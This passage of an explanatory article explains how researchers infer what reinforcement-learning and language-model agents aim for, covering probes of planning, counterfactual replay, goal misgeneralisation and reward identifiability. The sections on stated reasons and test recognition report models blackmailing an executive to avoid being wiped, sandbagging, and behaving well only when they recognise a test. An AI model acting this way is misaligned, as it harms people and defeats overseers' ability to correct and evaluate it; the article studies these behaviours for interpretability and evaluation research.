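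Towers and colleagues started with existing agents for three Atari games and retrained them with the extra outputs. With 25 outputs, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for instance 399 against 387 in Breakout. But a retrained agent may have learned different expectations even if it plays equally well, so explanations of it don't necessarily apply to the original.

The method can show whether an action changes the amount of reward the agent expects or only the timing. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired than if it waited, and after that the two predictions were the same. The researchers infer that if the agent doesn't fire now, it will probably fire a moment later.

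This also lets an inspector compare the agent's expectations directly with simulations, by averaging the discounted reward at each step over many rollouts and setting the averages beside the network's outputs. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.5 at step six after a forced lane change, but the rollouts average 0.1 there. The agent then overestimates that part of the future, even if errors at other steps make its total correct. The predictions are still averages, so an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a certain 0.5 or an even chance of 0 or 1. They are also not easy for people to use, since participants who saw such predictions in the goal-identification test did only moderately better than chance.

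### Future moves inside the network

Both methods so far require special training. If an agent's network already represents its future moves, an inspector may be able to find those representations after training. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found them in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for predicting the next state. Its network has a memory with a place for each square of the board.

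The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers the network stored for that square, yet both did far better than probes that received the board itself. This suggests that the network had already computed the predictions and the probes only read them out.

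Taken together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes an early set of predictions included a short, blocked route, and a later set replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

A probe might still find information that the agent doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's memory in favour of the long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved the long way:

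| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In most cases, random patterns worked in about 30 percent of levels, so almost any disturbance can sometimes push this agent off the short route. The probe patterns worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on these predictions.

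The result also shows a limit of Yau and colleagues' theorem. The probes learned from an agent that had finished training, but they used its internal activity rather than its action values, so ambiguity in those values didn't prevent them from recovering expected moves. An inspector could use similar probes at a branch state to check whether the chosen future matches the agent's plan, then use them again after the forced action. If the new plan leads straight back to the old route, the agent is undoing the deviation.

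It is unclear how many agents plan like this. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different network architecture and in an agent that plays a small version of Pacman, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The highway agents may well choose good actions without representing later actions.

### When a forced action leads somewhere unfamiliar

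An agent reaches the states in its chosen future through its own decisions, but the experimenter forces it into the alternative future. If the agent seldom met such states in training, its behaviour there may show confusion instead of a preference. For example, if an experimenter forces a car into the left lane and it slows to a crawl, a viewer might conclude that the agent prefers to drive slowly in that lane, when it has had hardly any training there.

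How unfamiliar the states are depends partly on how the agent explored. Many agents occasionally take a random action during training. If a highway agent does so 5 percent of the time, choosing evenly among five actions, it takes each action it doesn't favour in 1 percent of its visits to a state. Over 10,000 visits, that is about 100 attempts, which may be enough to learn what follows. But two particular unfavoured actions in a row come up only once in 10,000 tries, and three in a row once in a million. So forcing a sequence of actions takes the agent beyond its experience much faster than forcing one.

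The simplest precaution is to choose alternatives that the policy could plausibly have taken. If a policy gives its five actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.13, 0.015 and 0.005, the second and third are reasonable alternatives. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value has no such probabilities, but its training log may show how often it explored each action in similar states.

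This precaution has a cost, because the actions an agent almost never takes include the ones it most strongly avoids. An inspector who wants to know what the agent is avoiding has to force an unlikely action and then check for confusion in other ways:

- Look for recorded runs in which the agent reached a similar state by itself. If it behaves the same way there, the forced action probably isn't the cause.
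- Compare the rewards the agent expected with those it received. If they match in the chosen future but not in the alternative one, the agent doesn't know what to expect there.
- Train a copy of the agent for longer from the unfamiliar states. If the copy soon does much better by the same reward, the original was probably confused.

The last check changes the agent, so it can explain the original's behaviour but can't replace it in the comparison.

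### Branching a language-model agent

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act as agents. Such an agent writes some reasoning, uses a tool such as a file editor or an email program, reads the result and continues. Its branch state consists of the context (all the text it has received and written so far) and the environment, which includes the files it has edited. Restoring only the text could leave the agent with a record of fixing a file that is still broken.

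*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores an environment by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result is byte-for-byte identical. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue. As a placebo, it also repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue with fresh random choices. Suppose an agent failed at a task but succeeds in 60 percent of runs after the replacement. If it also succeeds in 40 percent of runs after its original action, the replacement accounts for only 20 percentage points, and the other 40 are due to chance.

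Without repeated runs, a comparison can easily give one action too much credit. In a case study from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, an agent read a test file, found the number it needed and fixed a bug. In the alternative future, it read the documentation instead and failed. The training method credited the whole difference to reading the test file, but the paper warns that one pair of random continuations doesn't establish what the action contributed.

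*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes another problem that averaging over many runs does not remove. When a program redraws one decision, the agent also makes every later decision again. An early step may therefore seem important only because many uncertain steps follow it. An inspector can estimate this effect by keeping the early decision fixed and redrawing only the later ones.

### Does the stated reason matter?

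Language-model agents often write down reasons for what they do. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these reasons reveal the agents' motives, using a fictional blackmail scenario. The model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the assistant wiped. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

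The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They went back to each sentence of the reasoning, had the model write a new continuation from that point 100 times, and recorded what it did. Deleting a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and compared the outcomes with and without it:

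D = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the share of runs with outcome x when the idea is absent, and q(x) is the share when the sentence is present. D is zero if the shares are the same. For self-preservation sentences, D was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half the runs ended in blackmail with the sentence and 47 percent did without it, D would be about 0.002. Ideas of self-preservation also disappeared after one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

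Macar and colleagues conclude that such statements are more like rationalisations than causes, but they don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part. Their caution is justified, because removing the sentence leaves the emails about the shutdown in the context, and these could influence the model even if it doesn't mention them.

In another experiment in the same work, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 cases in which it gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps without any single sentence revealing it, and a motive could do the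 same.

Changing the situation is therefore a better test of a motive than deleting a sentence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures in two roles, as the system in use and as its proposed replacement. The paper counts how often the model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A general preference for the status quo can't produce this reversal. However, the replacement's role involves arguing for its own installation, so some reversals may occur because the model is playing an advocate convincingly.

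### Resampled and inserted text

Writing a new sentence into the model's reasoning is equivalent to forcing an action. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which the model produces many possible sentences and the experimenter picks one with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan. Inserted sentences, whether handwritten or copied from other runs, mostly had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, while resampled ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 25 percent of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 11 percent of resampled ones. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit what they had been writing.

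Inserted text had a much stronger effect in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning partway and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was still below 0.7, the agent switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5 percent of cases.

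The two results probably differ because Okcu and colleagues named a particular move and required an answer at once, whereas the models in the blackmail scenario could keep reasoning and reject the inserted idea. An experimenter who wants to measure a preference should let the agent continue after the insertion.

Okcu and colleagues also show how a forced change can confuse an agent. They gave it the map from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The agent then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for that map. An observer who didn't know about the switch might think the agent preferred the wrong direction.

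The results also depend on where the experimenter branches. In this grid, the preferred move had stopped changing by about halfway through the reasoning in a typical decision, so resampling only the last few sentences would show little variation and could make the choice look more inevitable than it was.

An agent may also fail to act on information it has. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then tried to move that way. A rollout would show the agent hitting the wall, and a viewer would naturally assume that the agent had failed to detect it.

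### When the agent recognises a test

A language-model agent may notice that it is in a simulation. The emails may be implausibly convenient, the company may not exist, a website may return the same page every time, or an inserted sentence may be unlike anything the model would write. If training rewarded good behaviour in similar tests, the agent may have learned to behave well whenever it sees such clues, which wouldn't require any intent to deceive.

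Comparing two futures doesn't cancel this out, because both start from the same context and the agent may recognise the test in both. If it does, the difference between them shows how it chooses when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises 80 percent of tests and never acts harmfully in those, but acts harmfully in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real. An experimenter would see harmful actions in 2 percent of tests, a fifth of the rate in real use.

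Poor performance is just as hard to interpret. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment*, which included cases where OpenAI's o3 model appeared to be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson propose ways to distinguish scheming from confusion after a model has done something suspicious. Researchers disagreed in the comments about whether innocent explanations were enough to explain o3's behaviour. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya add that test environments can be contrived in many ways, which makes any motive harder to establish.

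An inspector can change the clues and see whether the behaviour changes. The AI company Anthropic has automated such experiments in a system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and has one model look for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new responses in each. To study whether a model recognises tests, the agent could replace an invented company with a realistic one or remove an overly convenient email. If harmful behaviour becomes more common as the scenario becomes more realistic, the original test probably understated how often it occurs. But an edit can also change the stakes or the available options, so several different edits should have the same effect before anyone attributes the change to recognition.

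Sorting the runs by whether the model mentions a test in its reasoning can reveal some cases of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the models did with the hint. The runs that mention a test may also differ in other ways, which would make the comparison unfair. Resampling until the reasoning doesn't mention the suspicion makes the runs more comparable, though the clues that caused the suspicion are still in the context.

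Tests can also become less informative with use. Anthropic says it has made substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. A newer model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may be less willing to blackmail people in general, or it may have learned how to act in stories like this one. Giving it the same choice in an unfamiliar scenario would help show which is true. An even better test would branch from a recorded session of real work, with its files and tools restored in an isolated copy, because the agent would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

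## Different aims that produce the same futures

Even if the simulator were perfect, the agent expected exactly what happened in it, and nothing revealed that it was a test, the pairs of futures would still fit more than one aim. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged in 2000, in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, that different reward functions can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. When they do, no amount of watching will show which of them the agent learned from.

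Some of these differences are harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Adding 1 to the reward for every step also leaves them unchanged if runs never end, because it raises every action value by the same amount, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Runs in Ms. Pacman do end, so this reasoning doesn't apply there.

### Moving the reward along the route

A change called potential shaping causes more trouble. It gives every state a number Φ, the potential, and replaces the reward for going from state s to state s′ with

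R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is 0 in any state that ends the run. Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can go straight to the office with the post, which earns 5, or go to the kitchen first and then bring coffee to the office, which earns 10 on arrival. The run ends in the office. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall and office gives:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
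|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Kitchen to office | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

From the hall, the kitchen route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. The direct route is worth 5 under both. The robot therefore fetches coffee either way, although it receives the original reward for delivering coffee and the shaped reward for entering the kitchen. Someone who watched both futures couldn't tell which reward the robot was using.

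This works for any potential. Along a route, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and with discounting the two cancel. After k steps, only the ends of the route are left:

γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

Two futures from the same branch state share s₀, so the second term is the same for both. The first term is zero if the run has ended and approaches zero if the run goes on forever. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

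In a short rollout, though, the first term remains. After one step, the kitchen future has earned 0 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped one, while the other future has earned 5 under both. Shaping also lowers the value of every state by its potential, which changes last-state importance. COViz could therefore rank the same pairs differently for two agents that always act alike.

In this case, the agent's action values can show which reward it was trained on. The reward for a step equals the action value minus the discounted value of the next state. For moving to the kitchen, that is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 if the robot trained on the original reward, and 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9 if it trained on the shaped one. A real network only estimates these values, so any errors carry over to the calculated reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse,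 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact action values determine everything about the reward except how the reward for an action divides among the states it might lead to.

Two rewards that give identical action values in one environment can lead to different choices in another. Suppose a truck lets the car into its lane half the time. A reward of 10 for getting in and 0 for failing has the same average as a flat 5 for trying, so the action values are identical. If staying put earns 7, the best policy under both rewards is to stay put. Now suppose drivers become more polite and let the car in 90 percent of the time. Trying is now worth 9 under the first reward but still 5 under the second, so the best policy is to try under the first and stay put under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where actions have different consequences in a new environment,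 a reward inferred in the old one may be essentially arbitrary.

### How strong is the preference?

A policy that always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. The robot would fetch coffee whether delivering the post earned 8.9 or −1,000. The policy also doesn't show how the rejected options rank against each other. If the robot could also go to the garden, its trips to the kitchen wouldn't show whether the garden is better than the office.

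Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in every environment larger than one state with two actions, at least two reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This matters to a developer who trains a new agent on an inferred reward, because training often stops short of the best policy, and the inferred reward may rank the remaining policies wrongly.

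An agent that sometimes picks worse actions can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(s,a))

where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 1, the robot would choose the kitchen over the office 98 percent of the time if their values were 9 and 5, but only 73 percent of the time if they were 9 and 8. The frequencies measure the gap. For agents like this, Skalse and Abate find that the remaining ambiguity does no harm, provided that the inferred reward is used in the same environment.

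However, the calculation requires knowing β. With β = 0.25, values of 9 and 5 also give 73 percent. The calculation also works only if the agent chooses this way, and the highway agents don't, because they always take the highest-valued action.

Recorded runs contain even less information about the reward than the full policy does. In states that an optimal agent never visits, the reward could be almost anything that doesn't make a visit worthwhile. Forced actions and rollouts from rarely reached states provide some of the missing information, if the agent has learned how to act there.

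### Preference or planning error?

Everything so far assumes a known link between reward and behaviour, such as always taking the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. An observer can see only the resulting policy, p(R).

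Many pairs of planner and reward produce any given policy. For a car that keeps right, they include:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Keeping right earns reward | Picks the best actions over the long run |
| Keeping right costs reward | Picks the worst actions over the long run |
| Whatever the car does earns 1, anything else earns 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing earns reward | Drives this way regardless of the reward |

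The second row reverses both signs of the first. A planner that reverses the sign of every reward and is given the opposite reward makes the same choices as the original planner with the original reward. All four descriptions fit every choice the car makes on any road. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can distinguish many rewards, but not these pairs.

Preferring the simplest description does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Given any planner and reward, a short extra program can compute the policy, and another can turn that policy into the third or fourth row of the table. These odd descriptions are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both signs also takes very little code. But a description that most people would accept has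 to include their actual biases in detail. For instance, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument that simplicity gives no basis for choosing between a reward and its opposite is strong. The claim that a sensible description must be much longer than the odd ones is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and concede that program length depends on the programming language. For example, a language could have a one-character command for the sensible description.

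People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few would be enough to infer preferences from behavior. Others have tried to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found in 2019 that this has serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate.

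Someone inspecting a trained agent is better placed to infer its aims than someone watching a person, because the training code is available. If the code shows that updates favoured actions with more reward, that is good evidence that the agent's planner doesn't seek the worst outcome. The inspector also hasn't seen the whole policy, so it matters whether a proposed aim predicts behaviour in new situations. The inspector can use "it keeps right" to predict what the car will do on a new road, but can't predict anything from "whatever it does earns 1" until someone runs the car there.

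The training code doesn't show whether the agent learned well, so a car that never learned to overtake can still look like one that prefers to wait.

### A coin at the end of every level

An agent can also learn an aim that differs from its training reward even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the problem goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

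Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In these levels, the aims "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same pairs of futures. An experimenter could force the agent to stop or step back, but it would then head right again with either aim, so running more pairs in these levels wouldn't show which aim it had.

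When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The coin often lies on the way, so how often the agent picks it up is a poor guide to its aim. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while the baseline got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned to pursue coins. *CoinRun* suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it.

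In the original experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the work in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. The 2023 follow-up reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in the changed levels, even though it received no reward information there.

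Moving the coin didn't show what the agent was aiming for instead. It might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right, and these two aims also produce the same futures in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept going right, so it wasn't aiming for the wall.

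The agent's value estimates suggested a different aim. This kind of agent has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates state values for use in training. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. An inspector who relied on last-state importance would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, even though the policy ran straight through it. The highway agents can't have this mismatch between values and actions, because they choose actions by their own value estimates.

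Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Shape and colour had identified the goal equally well in training, so only a state that separated them could show which one the agent had learned.

An agent pursuing the wrong goal can be hard to tell from one that is simply failing. Langosco and colleagues tried a formal test for the difference in a small grid. The test compares how probable a run would be if it came from an agent heading to some square, or from a device that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. Runs that headed for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while runs that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. The test requires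 a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Even in CoinRun, we could misjudge the agent's aim. The agent may be seeking coins but unable to recognise them away from their usual place, and it may run right because coins have always been there. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since an agent that only aimed to move right would behave the same way.

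### When is an outcome intended?

When the robot fetches coffee, it passes through the kitchen and ends up in the office, and a belief map can't show which of these places it was aiming for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) separates aims from side effects by defining intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

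One of their examples is a robot surgeon. A patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates and the patient dies. Did the robot intend the death? Suppose the operation succeeds in 10 percent of cases, survival is worth 1 to the robot and death 0:

| Guaranteed outcome if the robot doesn't operate | Value of not operating | Value of operating |
|---|---|---|
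| None | 0 | 0.1 |
| Death | 0 | 0.1 |
| Survival whenever the operation would have succeeded | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Guaranteeing death doesn't make waiting any more attractive, so the robot didn't intend the death. Guaranteeing survival in the cases where the operation would have worked makes waiting just as good, so in those cases the robot intended survival. The condition is:

value of the chosen policy ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome supplied

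The full definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, which excludes unnecessary outcomes. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to persuade her. She intends all three outcomes together, but not the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

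Under this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. If a robot has to acquire beans and resist being switched off to fetch coffee, it intends both, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. An agent doesn't intend side effects, even those it knows will happen. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, doesn't intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore doesn't settle who is to blame.

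### Supplying the outcome in both futures

If the agent's reward is known, an inspector can apply the definition to a pair of futures. In the invented highway pair, Agent 1's chosen future had seven right-lane steps and earned 56. The alternative had four right-lane steps, two lane changes and three fast steps, and earned 41. If the inspector credits the alternative with the three missing right-lane steps, it earns 65, which is more than the chosen future, so the agent intended to keep right. If the inspector instead credits it with the chosen future's slow driving, it loses its three fast steps and earns only 38, so driving slowly was a side effect. A viewer of the videos would have seen the car keep right and drive slowly every time, and couldn't have told that only one of these was an aim.

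Without a known reward, Ward and colleagues look for a change in behaviour. The experimenter supplies the outcome whichever action the agent takes and sees whether it still makes the same choice. As a rollout test, this takes four steps:

1. Name one outcome that the chosen future has and the alternative lacks.
2. Change the simulation so that the alternative brings about that outcome too.
3. Return to the branch state and let the agent choose again.
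4. Repeat with an outcome that shouldn't matter, as a control.

If the agent switches only when it gets the named outcome, that outcome was probably a reason for its choice. If it never switches, the outcome wasn't a sufficient reason on its own. In Ward and colleagues' CoinRun example, the standard agent still heads for the end of the level when the coin is placed directly in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. The agent trained on varied levels stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

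They prove that this behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent chooses the best policy for every change the experimenter could make, and prefers the chosen action only when that action is strictly better.

Few trained policies would adjust to a guaranteed outcome, because a network picks its action from its observation. If the experimenter secretly arranges for the patient to survive, the robot surgeon's observation doesn't change, so it operates as before. The test would then wrongly suggest that it never intended to save the patient. The same would happen with any outcome and any agent that can't perceive the guarantee.

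Showing the agent the guarantee may not help either, because an icon that means "coin already collected" is useless to an agent that has never seen one. In CoinRun's training levels, collecting the coin ended the run, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do afterwards. The experimenter could retrain the agent with the guarantee in place, but would then be testing a different policy.

It is often better to find a state where the outcome is secure in a way the agent has already learned to recognize. To check whether a car keeps right to avoid near misses, for example, we can use the empty left lane suggested earlier, because the car has probably seen empty lanes in training. If it moves left there, avoiding other cars was probably a reason for keeping right.

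With a language model, the experimenter can state the guarantee in words. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4, now an old model, to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word but carried on when the user said "apple" instead. However, the added words can change more than whether the outcome is guaranteed. When a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Ward and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, although a naive reading of the test would imply that it had.

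### Testing rival aims against each other

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) have the observer write down what the agent might want and check each guess against recorded behaviour. If no guess fits, the observer proposes another. Their method doesn't require the agent's reward or network, but it depends on the situations that happen to occur. An inspector with a simulator can also create situations in which the guesses predict different behaviour.

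To begin, the inspector writes down the rival aims before running anything. The list should include at least one error, such as failing to recognise the coin. For each possible branch state, the inspector then notes what an agent with each aim would choose. States where every aim predicts the same choice can be skipped, however dramatic the two futures look. The inspector runs the others several times, along with a baseline for how often the outcome would happen by accident, and crosses off the aims that predicted wrongly. For CoinRun, the record would look like this:

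| Aim | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes right | Goes right | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes right | Goes right | Passes through |
| Get the coin, but can't recognise it and searches to the right | Goes right | Goes right | Passes through |
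| What the agent did | Went right | Usually went right | Passed through, 114 times out of 114 |

Two aims remain possible, and the inspector could try to separate them by putting a coin beside a wall halfway along the level, where the coin looks much as it did in training. If the agent stops for that coin but runs past coins in the open, it was probably seeking coins and failing to recognise them. If it runs past that coin too, the test hasn't separated the aims, and the inspector should report both until someone finds a better test.
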